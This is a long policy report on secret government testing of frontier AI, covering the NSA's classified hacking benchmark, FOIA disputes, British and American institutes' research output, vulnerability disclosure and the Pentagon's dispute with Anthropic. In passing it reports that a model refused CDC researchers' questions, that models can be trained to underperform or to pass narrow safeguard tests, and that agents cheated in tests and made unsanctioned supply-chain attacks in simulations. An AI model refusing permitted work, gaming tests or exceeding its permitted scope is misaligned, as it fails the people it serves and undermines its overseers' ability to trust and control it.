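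The halt affects reports that CAISI could have published, whereas the tasks, scores and threshold of the NSA's hacking benchmark are secret from the start. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy, pointed out soon after Trump signed the order that the people who lose out from this secrecy include many of those who defend power companies and hospitals (*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, 2026). If a hospital's security chief knew that a model on general sale had passed the threshold, she might bring forward repairs planned for next year.

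Classification denies outside researchers the chance to find mistakes. They could dispute the weights behind CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, but they cannot do this with the NSA's benchmark.

A threshold makes such mistakes matter more. Suppose a model is covered if it solves at least 50 of 100 tasks, and two companies submit models that each have a 55% chance of solving any task. The models are equally dangerous, but luck would put them on opposite sides of the threshold nearly one time in four. An outsider who saw the scores could point this out, but a company that sees only its own result may suspect favouritism and have no way to check.

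Smaller developers may also not know whether their next model will qualify, whereas the largest companies commented on the draft framework and attended the August briefing. Five Democratic senators raised a related concern in a letter of 3 August, warning that companies and governments might choose Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

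An engineer without a clearance at the tested company may learn that her model crossed the threshold but not which tasks it solved, even though she may be the person best able to change the model. The NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share assessments with developers, so even staff with clearances have no right to the details.

Foreign governments have even less access to classified test results. Some British officials may see them through GCHQ, but a ministry in Brazil or Japan would have to take the NSA's word. Hickok doubts that many governments will trust an American spy agency to certify the AI they buy.

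She contrasts the secret process with the way governments assess drugs and vehicles, where they publish criteria and courts or journalists can examine the records. The comparison is limited because a published hacking test might well help someone break into a network, and a published crash test poses no similar risk.

### The case for secrecy

A good hacking benchmark should include the kinds of attack that worry the NSA most, some of which may rely on unpatched software flaws. Publishing such a task would immediately help criminals exploit the flaw, and organisations would remain exposed until they installed a fix. Hickok accepts that classification also keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

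Developers can also train on published tests, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model can really solve a share p of the tasks and has memorised the answers to a share m of them. Its score will be:

score = m + (1 − m) × p

A model that can solve 40% of the tasks and has memorised a fifth of the answers will score 52%. This error makes the model look more dangerous than it is in a test of hacking ability, but safer than it is in a test of safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse the exact requests in a safeguards test, and it will look safe until a user words the request differently. Max Fenkell, who handles Scale's relations with governments, gave this as a reason for governments to have their own tests, and Scale kept DualChem's questions out of circulation.

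Secrecy may also persuade companies to cooperate. A company is more likely to hand over an unreleased model that has no safeguards if it knows the model's weaknesses will not appear in the press before the company has fixed them. Publishing the threshold for hacking ability could also let a developer keep a model's measured ability just below it, or train the model to do badly on the relevant tasks.

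These are strong reasons to protect the tasks and answers, but weaker reasons to hide everything else. DualChem withholds its questions but publishes how many there are and how well the models did. Keeping test data private is an old practice in computer science and does not require classification. Publishing scores carries some risk, since criminals could use them to choose a model. But CAISI took that risk in July when it reported that GLM-5.2 would help write attacks, which a criminal could have learned by downloading the model and asking it.

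### Freedom of information

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and go to court if an agency refuses. On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy used it to ask about the White House's voluntary framework, including which companies were taking part and what legal authority it rested on. It sued four agencies on 1 September. Writing for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products. That claim goes further than the order, which makes participation voluntary, but outsiders cannot check how voluntary participation is in practice while the framework is secret.

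At the time, the White House defended its silence without claiming that everything was classified. Hale reported that, according to a spokesperson, the fact that materials are unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The two sides reached an agreement on the request that month. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 documents it had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirmed the refusal. The details come from Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a little-known website's summary of the government's letter.

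| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber threat information, privileged discussions |
| Draft of an AI security order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged discussions |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June to September | 46 | National security, the same law, confidential business information |

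The first claim is hard to reconcile with earlier accounts of the framework as unclassified, because the national security exemption covers only properly classified information. Officials may have classified the document later, which the rules allow even after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part. Alternatively, some passages may have been classified all along. In that case the government should release the rest, but it claimed that no passage could be released separately.

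Outsiders still learned from the list that the government was already deciding who got early access to models five weeks before it finished the framework. Each of the 28 messages identified trusted partners who could use a "covered model" before its release, and the earliest was dated 25 June. The government had apparently treated at least one model as covered by then. It has not announced any such decision. A judge can read the documents in private and order the government to release some of them, though American courts usually defer to officials on classification. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November.

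A request to the NSA would probably be less successful. A 1959 law lets the agency withhold even unclassified information about its organisation and activities. NIST has no comparable protection, so moving a test from NIST to the NSA reduces the public's right to information about it, whatever the test contains.

### The checks that remain

The House and Senate intelligence committees can see classified results. American law requires intelligence agencies to keep them informed, and they control much of the NSA's funding through legislation. But they do most of their work in closed session and have few staff who could judge a hacking benchmark, whereas the committees that oversee NIST normally meet in public and can call outside scientists to dispute an official's account. When unnamed officials disputed Senator Warner's account of what Mythos had done to classified systems, the public had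 no way to tell who was right.

The NSA also has an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can examine secret programmes and publishes some unclassified findings. An inspector could discover that officials had broken their own rules, skipped a required consultation or treated two companies differently. But inspectors rarely have the staff to answer scientific questions, such as whether 100 hacking tasks are a good measure of danger. The job is also less secure than it was, because Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, in January 2025.

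Hickok objected that the order gives no role to GAO, the auditor that reports to Congress. GAO can audit federal programmes whether or not an order mentions it. But intelligence agencies have often limited what its auditors may see, and a clause in the order would have strengthened GAO's case for access.

Classification harms peer review most. Other cleared scientists can examine the benchmark, but there would be few of them, and a government would normally choose them. They would also need to read more than the scores. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the testing of AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking only the result can hide serious mistakes. An agent might book the right flight after making an expensive error. British testers look for cheating by reading records of what agents did, but if the NSA's records are secret, only cleared people can do the same with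 them.

### How Britain publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute has close ties to GCHQ but still publishes named models' results on hacking tests. In a July 2026 post, it explained how it grades its narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and gave results for two Chinese models. The tasks can stay private, so publishing results need not spoil them.

Developers also publish findings from the British institute. Transformer noted that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos each list several weaknesses that the institute found, and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, but the public cannot credit it with them or judge its work.

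Britain's example is good evidence that a tester can work closely with security agencies and still publish. It is weaker evidence about the NSA's benchmark, because the institute's published hacking tests don't seem to contain secrets. The institute publishes far less about work that probably does, such as its work on chemical weapons. British law would not force it to be more open, because the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to GCHQ and exempts information that GCHQ has supplied to other public bodies. The institute publishes because its directors and ministers want it to, and they could change their minds as quickly as the White House did.

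### Remedies

Most proposals would keep the tasks secret and open up what surrounds them. The table sets out one way to divide the programme.

| Part of the programme | Best reason to withhold it | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and answers | They would help attackers and spoil the test | Number and general type of tasks |
| Scores | Criminals could use them to choose a model | Broad bands, some months after release |
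| Threshold | Developers could aim just below it | When it last changed, and who approved it |
| Trusted partners | Names come from companies' customer lists | Selection criteria |
| Framework | Some passages may be classified | All other passages |

An unclassified summary of each review could contain most of the table's last column. The Pentagon's operational test office already has a similar duty to Congress, but its annual reports did not stay on its website, as Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) described. A law on AI testing should therefore require officials to publish the summaries and keep them online. Congress could add this requirement to the bill that would make CAISI permanent, but the requirement would not bind the NSA unless the bill named the agency.

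Outsiders with security clearances could check what a summary leaves out. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, wanted the Pentagon's research centres to do this, much as independent assessors examine cloud computing services before officials approve them. A rotating panel of university scientists would depend less on the Pentagon than the centres do, but its members would take longer to get clearances.

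The NSA has tried outside review before. In 1993, to win public trust in Skipjack, a secret cipher in a government-designed chip for encrypting telephone calls, it let five cryptographers from outside the agency study the cipher. They reported that it was strong. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the part of the chip meant to let police with a warrant listen in. The reviewers' report had covered only the cipher. After the NSA published Skipjack in 1998, outsiders broke a slightly shortened version but not the full one, so the reviewers' judgment of the cipher held up reasonably well. Reviewers of the hacking benchmark would need a brief that covers the threshold, the scoring and how testers run the models, as well as the tasks.

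Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on an organisation's function, such as running a power grid. This would address the government's main objection to naming the partners, because a list of functions would not reveal anyone's customers. Published criteria would also give a rejected utility some basis for a complaint.

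The five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on access, with a classified annex if necessary. Regular reports to Congress could sensibly take the same form. The unclassified part should go to the intelligence committees and to the committees that oversee NIST, which know more about measurement. The senators also want Congress and the administration to write a public framework into law, which would be harder for a later official to withdraw than a web page.

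That could take years. The White House could publish the unclassified passages of its seven-page framework much sooner, so small developers would at least know what the government was asking them to join.

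## Which risks security agencies test and which they leave out

The White House framework that small developers cannot read deals only with hacking. Under the June 2026 order, a model becomes a covered frontier model because of its hacking ability, so a model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would stay outside the programme. The civilian testing centres have wider remits but also lean towards the threats that security agencies know best. Critics say that focusing on security pushes out attention to other harms, such as discrimination. Readers can partly check this claim against the centres' published work.

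### What the mandates name

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick told the renamed American centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The words "such as" leave some room for others. The centre also had to look for hidden back doors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. Lutnick also complained in the statement that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship, so he probably did not want the centre to judge what American chatbots say. In November 2026 NIST still listed the same three risks.

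The centre's priorities in practice are mostly commercial and strategic. NIST (2026) listed five in a March presentation: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Only secure deployment could cover harm to the public from an American model.

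The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the institute's initially open-ended task as "testing the safety of emerging types of AI". The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced the institute's new name in February 2025, said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Peter Kyle, the science secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change".

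Three months later the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* set out six areas of risk, two of which go well beyond weapons and crime. "Human influence" covers AI that persuades or deceives people, including the emotional bonds users form with chatbots. "Societal resilience" covers people's overreliance on AI, markets made unstable by AI agents, unreliable health advice and changes in the labour market. The institute described societal resilience, the broadest subject on its list, as a new activity for 2025, so it added this work after putting "security" in its name.

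| Mandate | Risks it names | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| American centre, June 2025 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, foreign influence through adversaries' AI | No stated exclusions |
| American order, June 2026 | Advanced cyber capability | Every other danger |
| British announcement, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Bias and freedom of speech |
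| British research agenda, May 2025 | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, crime, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence | No stated exclusions |

(Dual-use science is research that can serve good or harmful ends.)

### Counting the British institute's output

An organisation's work can differ a good deal from its mandate. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 97 blog posts from February 2024 to 26 October 2026, 25 from before its change of name on 14 February 2025 and 72 from after. The table puts each post under one subject, based on its title and summary. Undated posts are dated by their place in the list. The count leaves out research papers without a post.

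| Subject | Before (25 posts) | After (72 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems acting against people's wishes, and ways to control them | 1 | 18 |
| Hacking | 1 | 9 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 8 |
| Safeguards and attacks on models | 1 | 6 |
| Crime, including fraud and child abuse images | 0 | 3 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 2 |
| Testing methods, tools and tests that span several subjects | 12 | 13 |
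| Partnerships, plans and other news | 8 | 13 |

Another reader might classify about six posts differently. For example, a July 2026 post on agents that cheat in hacking tests is counted here under control, but it could also go under hacking or methods. Reclassifying these posts would not alter the main result that work on people and society did not shrink. It made up 8% of posts before the change and 11% after it. These numbers are too small to prove that its share rose, but they are poor evidence that it was cut.

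Growth is clearest in posts about hacking and about AI systems slipping out of control. Posts about hacking, crime, chemistry and biology together rose from 1 of 25 to 14 of 72. The increase fits the new name, but some of it must also come from changes in the models, because there was much less AI hacking to report in 2024.

None of the 97 titles and summaries mentions bias or discrimination, either before or after February 2025. The government's statement therefore ruled out a subject to which the institute had never devoted a post. Staff may have done smaller work on bias within broader projects, or planned some and dropped it, and a list of posts would not reveal either.

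The count also understates the institute's work on secret subjects. Only two posts cover chemical and biological dangers, both from October 2026, although the institute has tested models for them since its early months. The institute states in its research agenda that it leaves out details of its work on dual-use science because they are sensitive. Studies of voters are easier to publish than studies of nerve agents, so social research probably takes up a smaller share of the institute's effort than of its blog.

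### Persuasion, disclosure and agents that exceed their instructions

The institute still does substantial social research. In September 2025 it reported on a large study of how people use chatbots for political information and whether the answers inform or mislead voters, a subject close to the questions about speech that ministers had told it to leave alone. In December 2025 it published a large study in *Science* on what makes conversational AI persuasive.

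In June 2026 the institute released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems admit to being AI when someone asks. Its questions, in five languages and in both text and speech, are based on how real users try to find out. In an earlier institute survey of more than a thousand people, most British respondents thought AI should disclose that it is not human. Other posts covered sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user, and a pilot study, run with the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common tasks. The pilot measured output, so it can't show who might lose a job.

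In August and September 2026 the institute focused on agents that act outside their permitted scope. It disclosed the incident in its own cyber tests, and on 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. No criminal or foreign spy had asked for these attacks, so a remit limited to human misuse would not have covered them. Kyle had left room for such risks in his letter to Chi Onwurah ten days after the renaming, where he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" and wrote that the country must not ignore them.

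### The American record

The American centre has published much less, so comparing percentages would mean little. Its main published evaluations of named models are a better guide to which risks it tests.

| Date | Model | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards |
| December 2024 | o1 | Biology, hacking, software and AI development |
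| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | General ability, hijacking of agents, jailbreaks, Chinese propaganda |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability, including hacking |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability, hacking, safeguards |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking |

All six deal with computer security in some form, and none is about discrimination, jobs or users' wellbeing. The centre published no tests on those subjects under its old name either, so its published tests don't suggest that it dropped such work in 2025. They do suggest some narrowing within security. In 2024 the centre published results on models' biological abilities, while the public biology result from GLM-5.2 is about which questions the model refuses.

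The propaganda test comes closest to a test of political bias, but it covered only one government's narratives. The centre examined a chatbot's slant when officials could describe it as influence by a foreign adversary.

The rest of the centre's 2026 output is mostly about method and adoption. NIST lists its help for the agency that buys AI for the government, a review of how organisations monitor AI after deployment, guidance on the statistics of evaluations, and an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its *CAISI Research Blog* covers red-teaming competitions and cheating in tests. The monitoring work could in principle help a company notice any harm, including discrimination, though it would be up to the company to look for it.

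### Harms with an adversary and harms without one

A security agency designs its tests around someone who wants to do harm, and its secret knowledge is most useful for finding where that person's attempts would fail.

Most of the harms that critics worry about don't involve anyone who intends harm. An employer who uses a language model to sort job applications may have no wish to favour men. The discrimination exists only as a pattern across many decisions, and the evidence is in recruitment records, not intelligence files. Similarly, doctors and the companies' own conversation logs are the best sources on chatbots and mental health, economists with payroll data know most about the effects on jobs, and consumer bodies have the complaints about bad financial advice.

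*The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), a report from Britain's science department, DSIT, describes a different kind of test. The company Coefficient Systems generated nearly identical CVs for four jobs, changing only the applicants' names, and asked nine language models to rank the candidates 200 times for each job. The models showed racial and gender bias, and its direction depended on the job. One model tended to favour women for a human resources post and men for a senior software engineering post.

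The researchers summarised such results with a disparate impact ratio:

ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most favoured group

If a model given equal numbers of men's and women's names puts a man first in 120 of 200 rankings and a woman first in 80, the ratio is 80/120, or about 0.67. American regulators have traditionally treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. A model with no preference would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred tries, so 200 rankings are enough to detect it. The whole experiment took 7,200 rankings, required no security clearance, and probably cost at most a few hundred pounds in computing.

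There is an argument for including discrimination in the British institute's tests. Security agencies have little expertise in discrimination, but the institute has access to models before release, which equality researchers lack, and engineers who know how many times to repeat a test. Adding a CV test to its usual set would take very little of its time.

A better reason to keep the institute away from freedom of speech is that people disagree about which of a chatbot's political answers are acceptable, and many would dislike having a body that works closely with GCHQ decide. That objection hardly applies to counting how often a model prefers one name to another.

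The need for an adversary also helps to explain which social subjects security institutes still study. A hostile state could use persuasive chatbots in an election, and a fraudster could use a chatbot that claims to be human, so an institute can easily justify studying both. Bias in CV ranking is harder to justify studying because it is harder to link to an adversary. Unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents has no human attacker either, but the damage resembles that of a cyber attack, and network defenders know how to contain it.

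### The critics and the reply

Several organisations objected when Britain announced the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, was "deeply concerned", The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the move "disappointing" because it shifted attention from bias and transparency to crime and national security, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

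AI Now's criticism, though often grouped with these, is that a security institute may do even its security work badly. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf (2025), did not mention bias but warned that, "under the banner of security", testers might apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and clear AI systems for defence use before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation of safety, insulated from partnerships with industry.

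The usual defence of a narrow remit is that it allows more thorough testing, which answers Khlaaf more than Full Fact. The institute has a good case for this in hacking. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated tests, and it also had teams of cyber and AI specialists question models to find the upper limit of their ability, which automated tests tend to miss. The simulated company networks were in addition to these.

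The institute's early work on crime was much less thorough. It wrote a set of requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them many times, gave them to various models, and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, unsubstantial or substantial. It acknowledged that this covered only text and single questions, and measured whether a model complied rather than how useful its help was. It has since published a fuller method for fraud and cybercrime.

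The depth of the British institute's work probably comes more from money and staff than from the exclusion of bias. The institute more than tripled its technical staff after May 2024 and took on new social subjects in the same period. The American centre has a narrower remit and a far smaller budget, and its public work is shallower. The British institute also hasn't met Khlaaf's demand for distance from industry. Since the change, it has announced partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the voice AI company ElevenLabs.

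### Whether other regulators cover the rest

Kyle answered the complaint about bias by saying that other parts of his department were dealing with it. In his letter he named the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, which covers checks that organisations can use to show that an AI system is trustworthy.

The challenge gave four projects a little over £465,000 in total, less than 1% of the AI Security Institute's annual funding, and ended in March 2025, the month after the letter. Its results were useful. DSIT reported that all four projects found some bias in the systems they examined, though one, on software that reads financial news, found no significant gap between the Global North and the Global South.

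Three weeks before it renamed the institute, the government broke up the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, which had been responsible for assurance work. The unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) reports that the assurance team went to the new AI Opportunities Unit and the work on algorithmic transparency in the public sector went to the Government Digital Service. The unit presented the move as a way to put specialists closer to the work, but it also put people who look for faults in AI inside a team that exists to encourage its use.

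The more serious part of the reply concerns regulators. According to Computer Weekly, at least 13 regulators in Britain have remits that touch on AI, though none deals only with AI. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, records evidence that three of them gave to Parliament in February 2026.

| Regulator | What it covers | What its witness told the committee |
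|---|---|---|
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Discrimination and human rights | Its budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012 |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Personal data across the economy | It has enough power to intervene, and is gaining power to compel witnesses |
| Ofcom | Communications, including online safety | It has about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning |

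Andrew Breeze of Ofcom could not immediately think of a harm that none of the three regulators covered, but he said some AI chatbots and image generators were not clearly covered by the online safety rules. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the equality commission, thought healthcare was well regulated and social security much less so. She said the tax authority had suspected parents of leaving the country for good while claiming child benefit, and that in 63% of the cases they had not.

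Birtwistle, an outside witness, was more critical. He told the same committee in October 2025 that Britain had no regulator for AI in employment, recruitment and large parts of the public sector, Computer Weekly reported. Finance does have regulators, but a parliamentary committee concluded in January 2026 that the government, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England were "not doing enough" about risks to consumers and the financial system, according to Borden Ladner Gervais' *The UK Treasury Committee Disagrees With Regulators’ Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

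Kyle's reply is therefore only partly right. Discrimination law applies to an employer who uses a biased model, and the equality commission can act against that employer. But regulators mostly deal with how products are used after they go on sale. None of the three witnesses' organisations can approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. The commission's budget, which covers every kind of discrimination, is less than a third of the AI Security Institute's. An employer who buys access to a frontier model can seldom inspect it, and no British public body is responsible for routinely testing such models for bias before release.

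Legal protection is probably weaker in the United States. Civil rights and consumer laws apply to AI there too, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive customers. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, meaning discrimination shown by results without proof of intent. The bias in the CV experiment is mostly of this kind.

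### The science advisers' study

In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers that is the clearest recent statement of which AI risks the White House considers worth studying. RedState (2026), a conservative news site, lists the study's three areas as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability.

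Cybersecurity and biosecurity match the American centre's mandate. Model control is not in that mandate, and including it brings the United States closer to Britain, whose institute has published more on loss of control than on any other subject. It would have been hard to leave out after a summer in which AI agents broke into real organisations during tests. "Accountability" could include a company's responsibility for ordinary harms to its customers, but the White House has not defined the term.

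NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that a separate committee for law enforcement and consumer protection, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, will handle consumer harm. The task force also promised to talk to consumer and civil liberties groups. The committee can coordinate cases after people complain, while the advisers' study could lead to new tests. The study's three areas do not include jobs, although NDTV listed fear of widespread job losses among the main reasons for public alarm about AI before the midterm elections.

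## When the agency that tests a model also wants to use it

The security agencies that test frontier models also want to use them in their own work. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that his agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to make the most of it. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a model through the company's service, installing a copy on a government system or using it to test the security of classified networks. Measuring how dangerous a model is to the public would be a fourth use. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* presented his remarks mainly as a sign that the agency wanted to acquire advanced AI faster.

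### How a test becomes a trial run

Suppose a developer gives the NSA an unreleased model for 30 days under Trump's order. The agency runs its hacking benchmark, and the model does very well. The result is a warning about what the model can do, but it also gives the agency a reason to want the model, because the agency breaks into foreign networks. In the second week the testers try the model on real software, and it finds an unknown flaw in a common make of router. They can tell the manufacturer about the flaw, or keep it secret and use it for spying. When the 30 days end, the agency has to give up a tool it has just learned to use, unless it can agree a contract with the developer.

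This gives the NSA's director a reason to set the threshold low, since more covered models would mean more early access. He might also go easy on a developer whose model his agency hopes to buy. There is no public evidence that he has done either, but the threshold is secret, so outsiders could not tell.

The NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, also leads Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyber attacks. After Mythos appeared, he created a joint task force to put companies' models on both organisations' most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, and most of its technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center, which Biden told in 2024 to test models' hacking ability.

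The same experiment can serve both to test a model and to put it to use. In April the NSA was comparing Mythos with its own tools and methods for finding software flaws, according to Claw Times, a little-known website relaying a Bloomberg report. It was not clear whether Mythos had found anything new. By August the agency was running trials of the model on foreign networks and also using it to test the defences of American military networks, Defense One reported, citing The New York Times.

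### Software flaws found in testing

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a secret flaw or keep it. It published the charter for this process in November 2017. Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017) welcomed the publication as a step towards openness about a controversial process in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*.

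The danger of keeping flaws secret had become obvious that spring. Hackers had published an NSA attack tool, EternalBlue, which relied on a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly kept secret for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry worm used the tool to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals across England.

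Under the charter, a flaw goes through these steps:

1. The agency that finds the flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose or keep it. The NSA runs the secretariat, which alerts the other agencies.
2. They have five working days to object.
3. If the agencies cannot agree, a board from about ten departments and agencies decides, by a vote if necessary. It normally meets once a month and weighs how many people use the product and how much damage an attacker could do against the flaw's value for intelligence.
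4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tries to tell the manufacturer within seven working days. If it chooses secrecy, it reviews the decision every year.

The charter covers any newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known, however the government found it. A flaw that NSA staff find by running a developer's model should therefore go through the process. But the charter makes exceptions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations, and the details are classified. An agency could treat a flaw as exempt if it learned of the flaw under a confidentiality agreement with the developer.

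The process is also poorly suited to flaws in AI models themselves. A jailbreak is useful to a spy who wants to misuse another country's chatbot, and a developer often cannot fix it with a single patch. The board decides what to do about individual flaws, so it has no say over whether the NSA should keep using a model that finds hundreds of them.

The number of flaws is the more immediate problem. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, according to a short unclassified report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which did not include how many the government kept secret. If a model found 1,200 serious flaws a year, a board that met monthly would have to review 100 at each meeting. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argues in *After the Flood* (2026) that AI is finding so many flaws that the process needs to change.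 Kenway and Garcia had already concluded in *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2021) that the process lacked accountability, transparency and public trust.

Monthly public disclosures of all software flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, but attackers are known to have used only 0.23% of those disclosed in that period, according to Google research reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The flaws AI finds tend to be worse. Half of them let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others, probably because researchers point AI at the most sensitive software.

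AI also makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret, because a model that found it for the NSA can find it for somebody else. If ten other groups with similar models each had an independent 5% chance of finding a particular flaw within a year, the chance that at least one would find it would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Anthropic expected tools like Mythos to be widely available within 6 to 24 months, so a flaw found during a 30-day test may not stay secret for long. This risk weakens the case for keeping the flaw secret, but it also gives an agency that does so a reason to want the model's release delayed.

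Reporting has risks too. Attackers exploited one AI-found flaw, in software that companies use for remote access, within four days of its public disclosure. Someone also has to deal with the reports, and Gold Eagle, the government's programme for coordinating them, is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, although the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. Gold Eagle can presumably deal with a flaw the NSA finds only if the agency decides to pass it on.

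### The Pentagon's contracts and its demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and that summer it made agreements of the same size with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's terms for Claude allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

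These limits were written terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and it could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon did not treat them as a danger at first, since after 18 months of vetting it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control and that lawmakers had not foreseen what AI could do with data on Americans when they wrote existing laws. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" in all its AI contracts.

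Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers whose products could expose the government to spying or sabotage. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

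Anthropic refused on 26 February. Trump issued his order to every agency the next day, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and gave its own staff 180 days to remove Claude, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

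### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models, and its only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it did not trust the company. Lin noted that officials had kept negotiating a contract immediately after the ban. She accepted that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes, but the Pentagon had also barred its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military.

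On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the majority held does not require a bad motive. What counts is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the judges wrote, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law did require malicious intent.

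The majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic had promptly worked with the government to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority worried that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory change it through updates, which is true of every company that sells a model.

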